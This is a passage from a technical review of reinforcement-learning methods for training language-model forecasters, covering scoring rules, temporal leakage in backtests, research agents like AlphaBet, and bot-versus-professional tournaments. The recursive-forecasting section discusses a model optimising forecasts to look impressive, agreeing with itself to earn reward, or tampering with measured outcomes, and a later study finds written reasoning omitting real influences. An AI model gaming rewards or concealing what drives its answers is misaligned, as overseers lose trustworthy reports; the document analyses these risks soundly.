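1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, or −q² if it is wrong

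Chandak and colleagues call this a Brier score, but here higher is better. It runs from −1 to 1, and an answer with a probability of zero always scores zero. (RLCR, a method covered later, uses the same formula as its reward.)

The team compared three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average Brier score fell below zero, the score it would have received for giving every answer a probability of zero. Rewarding the Brier score alone improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards together cut this to about 4% and gave the highest accuracy, with a Brier score as good as with the Brier reward alone.

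The formula explains the "Unknown" answers. If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

2pq − q²

As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected score is best when q equals p, where it is p². A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores at most 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". The researchers had also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have magnified such small differences.

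With the accuracy term, the expected reward for an honest guess becomes p + p². The same 5% guess now has an expected reward of 0.0525, 21 times as much as before. The extra term does not depend on q, so the model still does best by stating its true confidence. Answering "Unknown" to hard questions may be fine for a user, but during training it gives the model no feedback on which guesses would have been right.

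### OpenForecaster's results

For the final version, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 52,183 news questions and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With each question, the model received up to five short excerpts from news articles published at least a month before the event. They trained it on the full set of questions five times, whereas the earlier 14-billion-parameter forecaster was trained on each question only once because a second pass led it to recall outcomes. They tested the model on later events, so it could not score well just by remembering the training answers. They found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order.

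The main test had 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that were not in the training set. OpenForecaster answered 33% correctly. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. OpenForecaster was also more accurate than Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but less accurate than some other models.

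Results on other tests were mixed. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside benchmark, OpenForecaster was the most accurate model by a wide margin and had nearly the best Brier score. With so few questions, chance alone typically moves a model's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, OpenForecaster did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Ye and colleagues later retested the recipe (see the next section).

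The same data also improved models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, and raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 25 percentage points. The gains were therefore not limited to Qwen models, some of which have improved at mathematics even with random rewards.

Part of the improvement is better-judged confidence. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 open-ended questions, training raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the Brier score from −0.009 to 0.086. The original model could have achieved about half of that Brier gain with the same answers by assigning each one 19.3% confidence, which would have scored 0.037. At the new accuracy, assigning 22.4% to every answer would have scored only 0.050, so the trained model's confidence must have been higher, on average, for correct answers than for wrong ones.

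A model's score can rise without its answer improving. When asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff, the untrained model gave a wrong answer with 85% confidence. The correct answer was India. The model's confidence fell to 60% after 400 training steps and to 30% after 800, but its answer was still wrong. Its score rose from −0.72 to −0.09.

Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from newer knowledge instead of better reasoning. Qwen3 usually treated 2024 as the future, and the training questions covered events up to April 2025. On a question about a US Secretary of State's demand for records from Harvard, the model first named Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, with 95% confidence. It later switched to Marco Rubio, the correct answer. It might have learned to read the question more carefully, or learned from the training questions who held which office.

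The researchers also tested whether the model's forecasts for events up to 2028 were logically consistent. For example, the probabilities that an event will and will not happen should add up to 100%. One measure is based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against contradictory forecasts, and the other is statistical. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on the two measures, but its detailed results and the team's summary give only 15% and 4%. The model became much more consistent about the chance of two events both happening, but on the simple check of an event and its opposite, it became 46% worse on the first measure and 37% worse on the second. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, so this test provides little evidence about how accurate the long-range forecasts are.

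### Better calibration on other subjects

OpenForecaster's most interesting result on whether learning spreads to other tasks is that training on forecasting questions also improved the model's calibration on three tests that don't involve forecasting. The tests were SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (questions across many academic subjects). The model took all three without access to news articles.

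This shows that calibration learned from uncertain news events can carry over to questions about chemistry or history. But it does not show that forecasting practice made the model better at solving science problems, because calibration can improve without any change in the answers. A model that is right 40% of the time and always gives 90% confidence has a calibration gap of 50 points. If it gives the same answers with 60% confidence, the gap falls to 20 points.

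Chandak and colleagues suggest using the better calibration to reduce false answers, for instance by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know". That would help only if the model's low-confidence answers are wrong more often than its other answers, which better calibration alone does not guarantee.

### Future-as-Label

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the news available on a given date to write a yes-or-no question about what will happen next. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then searches later sources for the outcome. The system never writes a question from an article that reports the result, which avoids much of the hindsight in OpenForecaster's questions. Some bias may remain, since the researchers discard questions that Gemini cannot settle with confidence.

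Future-as-Label trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The researchers kept probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limited the penalty for a confident mistake to about 6.9 points. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

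The tests covered forecasts made from February 2025 onward, on 293 Metaculus questions and 500 questions from the researchers' own system. Lower is better in every column. The ensemble is the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model.

| Model | Metaculus Brier score | Metaculus ECE | Generated questions, Brier score | Generated questions, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
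| Ensemble of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

This is a large improvement from training on about 5,000 questions, and it also appears on questions written by people. But the untrained model was very badly calibrated, and its Metaculus score was hardly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Such a model can improve its score a lot just by learning how confident to be.

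The study lacks a comparison that would show how much of the gain came from this. The researchers could have recalibrated the untrained model's forecasts, using a simple formula fitted to the training questions to replace each stated probability with the frequency observed for forecasts like it. Recalibration adds no new insight into particular events, so if the trained model still beat the recalibrated one, it would have learned something more.

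The ECE figures allow the same rough estimate as for the 14-billion-parameter forecaster. If the gaps were even across the scale, the model's calibration error on Metaculus would be 0.218², or about 0.047, before training and about 0.011 after. Better calibration would then explain 0.036 of the 0.068 improvement, or a little over half. Ideal recalibration would improve the untrained model's score to about 0.200, still worse than the trained model's 0.179. But if the gaps were uneven, the calibration error would be larger and recalibration could achieve more, so the published figures don't show how much of the improvement came from better calibration and how much from better discrimination.

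Brier scores also depend on how often the answer is "yes". In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects AI forecasts, only 15% of the prediction-platform questions ended in "yes". A forecaster who always said 15% on such a set would get a Brier score of about 0.128, better than any in the table. A model can therefore improve a lot on questions like these by learning that most of the events people ask about don't happen.

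### Answers that leak from the future

When forecasters are tested on past events, which is called backtesting, many systems search the web with a filter meant to return only pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 settled Metaculus questions and nearly 39,000 pages. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the forecast date, and for 41%, at least one page directly revealed the answer. An AI judge rated the pages, and its ratings exactly matched those of human reviewers about 76% of the time.

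The leaks came about in several ways:

- A database of missile tests first went online in 2017, but its owners kept updating it through 2023.
- A 2016 article about North Korea had a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page about NATO gave 2020 as its last update but described Finland joining in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there had not been one.

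El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions for which the search had found the answer. The forecasting model's Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks and 0.242 with clean pages, which was about the same as with no pages. These were the worst cases, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller. But the difference of 0.134 is about twice the improvement that Future-as-Label achieved on Metaculus, so leakage could easily be mistaken for a successful training method.

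Search rankings can leak later information even when every page predates the cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018. The results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. *TEMPO* (2026) found that models told to ignore later information still cited share prices from after the cutoff, and that adding a search tool with a strict date filter often made the leakage worse.

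OpenForecaster avoids live search by using Common Crawl News, an archive of monthly snapshots that don't change. *The Corroboration Illusion* uses the same archive and dates each article by when the archive collected it, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. Future-as-Label relies on publishers' dates, so it is more likely to include articles edited after those dates.

Some forecasting questions can be answered by logic alone. *Pitfalls* compares this to a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The traveler could know the answer by 2035 only if it was "yes". Likewise, if a backtest includes a question on whether a civil war will begin by 2036, and the answer is already known, the war must have begun. The paper found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

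Leakage does more damage in training than in testing. It inflates test scores, but OpenForecaster's run on unfiltered questions suggests that in training it also teaches the model to look for leaks instead of weighing evidence.

### Questions that expire

A set of past questions also becomes less useful as new models are released. OpenForecaster's training questions end in April 2025, so a model with a later cutoff may already know many of the answers. Developers can repeat the process with newer articles, and the training set cost only about $2,200 to make. But the questions always have to come from the period between a model's cutoff and the present, which is short for a new model.

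It is also hard to know exactly when the period begins, because developers publish cutoff dates as a guide for users and don't guarantee them. *Pitfalls* describes a version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting that month. It could have guessed, because the press had already discussed a possible visit in October. The paper recommends using events from after a model's release, since its weights cannot contain anything later. Alibaba has not published a cutoff for Qwen3, which came out in April 2025. OpenForecaster's test starts in May, but Future-as-Label's starts in February. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it had not memorized many of the outcomes, though training could have made it better at using those it had.

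Removing the test questions from a model's training data would not be enough to prevent leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model can still learn about an outcome from reports of related events. This leakage is hard to measure because more recent knowledge can also legitimately improve a model's forecasts of events near its cutoff.

The biggest limit is how far ahead the model can learn to forecast. Training can only score forecasts of events that have already happened, so if a model's cutoff was a year ago, news from the past year can't be used to train it on five-year forecasts. The method therefore teaches forecasting over days or months.

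### Training on tomorrow's events

The surest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this every day. It collects information from 72 websites and produces about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas will fall within a certain range, then keeps 500. At 8 p.m., the model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores these attempts with their full reasoning. At 8:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, assigns rewards to the stored attempts and trains the model on them.

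The team trained three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions, and accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved over the eight days. The models also improved on a separate test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. A model can therefore learn from only a few thousand questions, even when the outcomes arrive a day late.

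It is less clear what the models learned. They could look up prediction markets and betting odds, so they may have learned to find and copy other people's forecasts. Han and colleagues call this an open problem. Their system also discards questions when it cannot find the outcome at the scheduled time, and over five days it discarded about 36% of them. The discarded questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since they include questions about events that organizers postponed or canceled.

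Longer delays would be harder to handle. By the time a 30-day forecast could be scored, daily training would have changed the model about 30 times, so the stored attempt would come from a much older version. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

### A chain of short forecasts

In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a model trained only on quick feedback. The proposal comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and is not an experiment. Arun is concerned that developers can check short-range forecasts against facts but have to grade long-range ones by how convincing they look. A model that optimizes only for its next reward would then have an incentive to make its long-range forecasts impressive instead of accurate.

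The solution is to have the model predict its own next forecast. Suppose an election takes place on November 7. On August 7, the model predicts its September 7 forecast, and a month later the developers score that prediction by how close it came. They score the September forecast the same way against the October one. They score only the October forecast against the election result.

This should encourage honest forecasts at every step. Suppose that in August the model gives equal odds to its September forecast being 80% or 40%. With a squared-error score, its best answer is the average, 60%, which is also its true estimate of the candidate's chances. If it predicted a mistake in its September forecast, it would also predict that the September version would have a reason to correct that mistake. The September forecast is also a less noisy target than the election result. The 60% forecast will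 miss the September forecast by 20 percentage points either way, but will miss the election result, which counts as 0% or 100%, by 40 or 60 points.

Arun compares this to temporal difference learning, an established method in which a system adjusts each estimate toward the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (next estimate − old estimate)

This version applies to cases like the election, where there is no reward before the end and later rewards count in full. Temporal difference learning mainly makes a system more capable, while recursive forecasting is meant to get a capable model to use the skill it already has.

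Errors can build up along the chain. If the model predicts that each forecast will lean 2 percentage points toward optimism and adds 2 points of its own, a chain of 12 forecasts could end up 24 points too high. Arun calculates that this bias grows steadily under the Brier score but exponentially under the logarithmic score. Training should reduce the bias, because the model loses reward whenever a forecast differs from the next one.

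Arun sets out other limits of the proposal. The model must believe that the developers will score it this way. Its forecasts must not influence the outcomes they predict, as they might if AI companies read a prediction that their rivals would speed up and sped up too. Developers also shouldn't train another AI system to produce favorable forecasts, since that system could learn to tamper with whatever the forecasts measure.

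Above all, the last forecast has to be checked against a fact the model cannot control. Otherwise, the model could earn full rewards with any set of forecasts that agreed with one another. The chain provides earlier scores, but the fact arrives no sooner. For an event ten years away, every score before the tenth year depends on the model's own later forecasts.

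## AlphaBet and other forecasting agents that do their own research

Training can improve a model's forecasts by teaching it to find better evidence, to weigh the same evidence better, or to state more sensible probabilities without understanding the events any better. Most of the forecasters covered so far worked from articles that researchers had picked for them, so training could not teach them to find evidence. AlphaBet and several other recent systems do their own research during training. Tests suggest that AlphaBet learned to find slightly better articles, but that most of its improvement came from the probabilities it gave after reading them.

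### Mantic: training on prepared research

The forecasting company Mantic uses search agents to gather and summarize information about a question. A prediction model then reads the summary and describes several scenarios, each with its own weight and range of dates, which are used to calculate the probability that the event happens by the deadline. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post with Mantic, describes how Mantic trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the prediction model, using about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen by a given date. The search agents ran only once per question, before training began, so the model learned only to use research it was given.

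Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus. The site's baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Always saying 50% scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. In other words, the probability it typically gave to the actual outcome (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to 69%.

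A forecaster could earn part of that score without knowing anything about the events. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of such questions ended in "yes", and forecasting 18.8% for every new question would have scored 22.3. The trained model's lead over this constant forecast grew from 16.3 points to 23.5.

Mantic also trained the model without the summaries or the scenario tools. The model gained only 3 points, compared with 7 when it had them, and it never reached the score that the untrained model got with them. On this test, the summaries and tools therefore helped more than training alone. Mantic removed both together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

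The 7-point gain may be partly due to leakage. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. Even if no question appeared in both sets, the model could have learned how some of the tested events turned out from training questions about later, related events.

The trained model seems to have learned something that other models lack. When Mantic looked for the best combination of five forecasts, it chose two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. A model's value in such a combination depends on both its accuracy and how much its mistakes differ from those of the other models.

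### Levy: limits set by the information supplied

A model that sees only a short summary can improve its forecasts only as far as the summary allows. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) found signs of this limit. Levy gave three Qwen2.5 models short news summaries for 512 busy Polymarket markets and rewarded forecasts close to the market price.

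| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | |

All three models outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the largest did no better than the smallest. Levy concludes that the summaries limited their performance. When Levy supplied longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small trained models, which fits that explanation.

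The scoring rule may also have contributed to the plateau, since the models may have been close to the maximum score. The score is the negative cross-entropy between forecast and price, so even a forecaster who matched every price exactly would score below zero. On a market priced at 10%, for example, the best possible score is −0.33.

The trained models also relied on what they read, even when it was wrong. One question was whether Israel or Iran would break their ceasefire by July 11, 2025. The summary wrongly concluded that the answer must be yes, and a trained model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

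Levy also let models look up old versions of Wikipedia pages and rewarded them for real outcomes, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blames the noise in single outcomes, and a separate experiment supports this. It used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, and treated each answer as the percentage chance of a "yes". When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained only on the results of these weighted coin flips, training on 512 problems usually improved it no more than rewarding correct formatting did. However, Levy used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and wrote in a note added in October 2026 that this division weakens these results.

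Levy has since trained a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, in a cached version of the internet, where the search tools, archived web pages and financial data include nothing from after the forecast date. The trained model beat larger commercial models and was still improving, but the test had only 100 questions, too few to rank forecasters reliably.

### AlphaBet: several forecasts from each outcome

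Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet (October 2026) on GLM-4.5-Air, the 106-billion-parameter model they also used to test GRPO's division. The agent can search a news archive that excludes articles dated after the forecast date, read articles in full and run calculations in Python before it gives a probability for each possible answer.

Each training event supplies several forecasts. An agent might forecast the same election a month, two weeks and three days before the vote, with more news available each time, and all three forecasts are scored against the result. This turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. All the forecast dates came after the model's release, so it could not have memorized the outcomes.

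The main test, Forecast-Dojo, covers 230 later Polymarket events with an average of about eight possible answers each. The Brier scores therefore use the same multi-class scale as in their GRPO test, from 0 to 2, where lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, this score is twice the ordinary Brier score, so always answering 50% scores 0.5. Giving eight answers equal probability scores 0.875. The second test, FutureX, has 343 questions.

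| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo Brier | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | FutureX Brier | FutureX accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's recipe | 0.765 | 42.8% | 0.583 | 52.6% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates per event | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
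| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

On Forecast-Dojo, the untrained model did only slightly better than giving every outcome equal probability. Training made it about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but both still did worse than the market. On a geometric average, the untrained model gave the actual outcome about half as much probability as the market did, and the trained model, AlphaBet, gave it about two-thirds as much.

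On Forecast-Dojo, AlphaBet's accuracy, meaning how often the answer it rated most likely was right, rose by 8.9 percentage points. Making its probabilities less extreme could not have produced this gain, because that doesn't change which answer is rated most likely. AlphaBet must have become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those within three days. This is an easy way to get more practice from slow feedback, though it adds no new outcomes. The single-date version had only a quarter as many tasks, so it repeated each one about four times as often for the same amount of training, which may explain some of its disadvantage.

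Ye and colleagues also tried letting the agent keep a notebook from one date to the next. This did not improve the results, perhaps because the agent earned a separate reward for each forecast and none for writing notes that helped with later forecasts.

### Separating the search from the forecast

Ye and colleagues divide an agent's avoidable error into an information gap and a reporting gap. The information gap is what the agent loses by missing useful articles. The reporting gap is what it loses by stating a probability that the articles it found do not support. For a yes-or-no question on the ordinary Brier scale,

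avoidable error = average of (a − h)² + average of (h − f)²

where a is the probability that the whole archive supports, h is the probability that the agent's own articles support, and f is its forecast.

Suppose an agent forecasts two equally common kinds of event, one with an 80% chance of happening and the other with a 40% chance. The agent can't tell them apart from the articles it has found, but it could with one more. Without that article, the best forecast for both is 60%, but the agent says 70%. Missing the article adds 0.2² = 0.04 to its expected squared error, and overstating the chance adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total increase of 0.05.

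Training on the Brier score reduces the sum of the two gaps, but the final score doesn't show which one shrank. To find out, the researchers saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet each found for the Forecast-Dojo questions. They then asked four models without search tools to make forecasts with these articles and with no articles. The table gives multi-class Brier scores.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by the untrained model | Articles found by AlphaBet |
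|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

AlphaBet's articles improved every model's score, by 0.011 to 0.016. The benefit is small but probably real, since it also appears in two models from other companies. When AlphaBet and the untrained model read the same articles, AlphaBet scored 0.058 to 0.060 better, so its advantage in using the articles was about four times as large as the benefit of the articles themselves.

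More than half of that advantage (0.035) remained when neither model had articles to read, so this part can't come from weighing evidence. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 for giving every answer equal probability, so its guesses were overconfident. AlphaBet scored 0.765, about the same as an equal split. Training seems to have made AlphaBet less confident when it had little information, which is useful but doesn't help it identify the right answer.

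AlphaBet reading its own articles scored 0.074 better than the untrained model reading its own. About 0.035 of this gain appears even without articles, another 0.025 appears only when there are articles to read, and 0.014 comes from finding better articles. The 0.025 gain is the best evidence that AlphaBet learned to weigh evidence, although better-calibrated confidence could explain some of it. Recalibrating the untrained model's forecasts before the comparison would have shown how much.

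The full agents differed by more (0.105). Part of the extra difference may come from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score of 2 in the main test but counted as an equal split in this one.

Evidence still mattered, since having articles at all improved AlphaBet's score by about 0.13, far more than the 0.014 it gained from finding better ones. Training may have improved the search so little partly because the reward arrives only after the final forecast. Xu and colleagues note that such rewards give little guidance about which earlier actions helped.

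### OpenForecaster's recipe on the same model

OpenForecaster's method trains a model on articles chosen in advance, so it should mainly improve the reporting. Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air with 52,183 newly generated questions, then gave the trained model the same search tools as AlphaBet. The trained model's Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on Forecast-Dojo (0.765 versus 0.731) but better on FutureX (0.583 versus 0.612). It also did less research, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4, possibly because the training never rewards searching.

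The answer format could also explain the decline on Forecast-Dojo. OpenForecaster gives one answer and a confidence level, and Ye and colleagues split the remaining probability equally among the other answers. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 45% and 5%. If a model correctly names the most likely candidate with 50% confidence, its forecast becomes 50%, 25% and 25%. This adds 0.08 to its expected Brier score, more than twice the 0.034 decline on Forecast-Dojo. The retest shows that the recipe does not transfer well to this setting, but it does not show that the recipe made the model worse at judging evidence.

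### A winning score no better than 50%

In another experiment from October 2026, a much smaller agent finished ahead of several leading models. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The agent could search the live web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. The researchers hid the market price because models that can see it mostly copy it.

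On 265 yes-or-no test questions, the trained agent had a Brier score of 0.254, and Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 0.256. With so few questions, a lead of 0.002 could easily be due to chance. More importantly, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the trained agent. Afifi and colleagues themselves score unanswered questions at 0.25, yet they describe the result as beating the frontier.

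The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those that the market had priced between 10% and 90%. They were still somewhat predictable, because the market scored 0.189. On the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%, the agent's lead over Opus grew to 0.007, but the agent scored 0.274, even further behind a constant forecast of 50%.

Training did change the agent's behavior. It answered nearly every question, up from 79%, and its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its search attempts also fell, from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as learning when not to search. But the system allowed only three searches per question, so part of the drop may be the agent learning to stop at that limit.

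In the paper's run with search switched off, training cut the agent's calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103, an improvement at least as large as with search on. So the agent can learn to give better-calibrated probabilities without learning to search, even though the paper's subtitle is "Learning to Forecast by Learning to Search".

A forecast can score well even when the research behind it is poor, as in one attempt that the paper prints in full. The question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, and the forecast date was June 11. The trained agent searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned about what he might do if elected. Filters blocked the pages it tried to open, and it found no recent news. It answered 20%, no meeting took place, and the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

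### Whether the reasoning improved

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions for reasoning errors, such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without good reason. Models predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with such errors as in attempts without them. With only 30 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from sound reasoning, but the result suggests that a reward based only on the outcome is a weak signal of how well a model reasoned.

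A more direct test is to stop the model from reasoning and see what changes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied two forecasters that the company Eternis had trained with reinforcement learning on OpenForecaster's questions. When the 32-billion-parameter version had to answer immediately, it gave the same answer as it did after reasoning on 67% of the questions, and stated almost the same confidence. Reasoning first made it only 1.9 percentage points more accurate, and corrected 4% of its wrong immediate answers.

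The written reasoning also left out some of what influenced the forecast. The researchers tested the 8-billion-parameter version by removing one article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, but in 23% of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Like Levy's models, this one also relied too readily on the text it was given. When the researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts, the model changed its forecast and openly cited that article for 81% of the questions.

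These findings don't rule out that training improved how the models use evidence. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes a word, so it could weigh the articles well and then add an explanation that contributes little. The tests also covered only trained forecasters, so they don't show whether training made the explanations more or less informative.

More elaborate reasoning did not make untrained models more accurate either. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on questions about past events, using only information available at the time. Access to a dated news archive raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%. Without the archive, asking the models to map the causes of an event lowered accuracy from 58.7% to 56.6%. Combining the two gave 64.4%, less than the archive alone. The maps helped the models identify more of the events that later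 proved important, but the models struggled to turn that information into sensible probabilities.

*Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) has the clearest before-and-after comparison, though on a narrower task. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to predict sharp monthly rises in an index of supply problems, then used an automated evaluator to look for particular habits in the model's written reasoning.

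| Habit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from how often such events happen | 9% | 50% |
| Uses an explicit forecasting model | 25% | 96% |
| Links evidence to the outcome | 67% | 70% |

The model learned to reason much more like a statistician, but it connected the news to the outcome about as often as before. Its scores followed a similar pattern. On 452 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.143 to 0.079. Always predicting the average rate from the training data would have scored 0.095, so about three-quarters of the improvement only brought the model level with that simple rule.

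The rest required distinguishing likely disruptions from unlikely ones. After training, disruptions occurred in 16 of the 46 cases to which the model gave the highest probabilities, up from 6 before training. This is good evidence that the model got better at telling cases apart, but it was also given recent index values, so it may have learned patterns in the numbers rather than a better way to read the news.

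If outcomes are a poor measure of reasoning, developers can try rewarding the reasoning directly. Chai and colleagues had another language model grade each stage of an agent's research without access to the event's outcome. The grading model assessed the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence and the basis for each probability, and penalized invented facts. The agent also had a tool for replacing its search history with a short summary of its evidence and current forecast.

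On 126 Polymarket questions, this 35-billion-parameter agent reached a Brier score of 0.147, better than GPT-5.5's 0.205 but still behind the market's 0.134. Most of the improvement came before the judge was involved:

| Stage | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 |
| With the summary tool | 0.193 |
| After training on example attempts | 0.162 |
| After reinforcement learning from the judge's grades | 0.147 |

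The last step improved the score by 0.015, which could be chance on so few questions. The improvement was larger on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, where the score fell from 0.192 to 0.151. A model can therefore become a better forecaster by training on feedback that arrives long before the outcome, but that feedback is another model's opinion, and the method isn't reliable yet. Training with the same grades and algorithm but without the summary tool or the example attempts worsened the agent's Polymarket score from 0.221 to 0.238.

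## Metaculus and ForecastBench: AI forecasters against people

Live forecasting tournaments rule out leakage, because nobody knows the outcomes when forecasters submit their answers. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, both compare AI systems with skilled people this way. By summer 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the people in both comparisons. Most of the documented improvement came from better general-purpose models and, more recently, from better research software built around them. Little of it seems to come from training models on the outcomes of past predictions.

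### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, for automated forecasters, or bots. A bot is usually a language model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model search tools, runs it through several steps and combines its answers. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picked for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions.

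The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period. To choose a team of ten bots, Metaculus ranked them on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so no bot could earn its place through luck on the shared ones. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team then received

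head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If an event happened after the bots said 60% and the professionals said 75%, the bots scored −22. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
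| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The first five rows come from Metaculus's spring analysis. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it, and a score of −1.25 means almost 99%. The first four tournaments show no clear trend. The score rose by nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, which is about four times the standard error of the change. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be chance, although the two tournaments used different questions.

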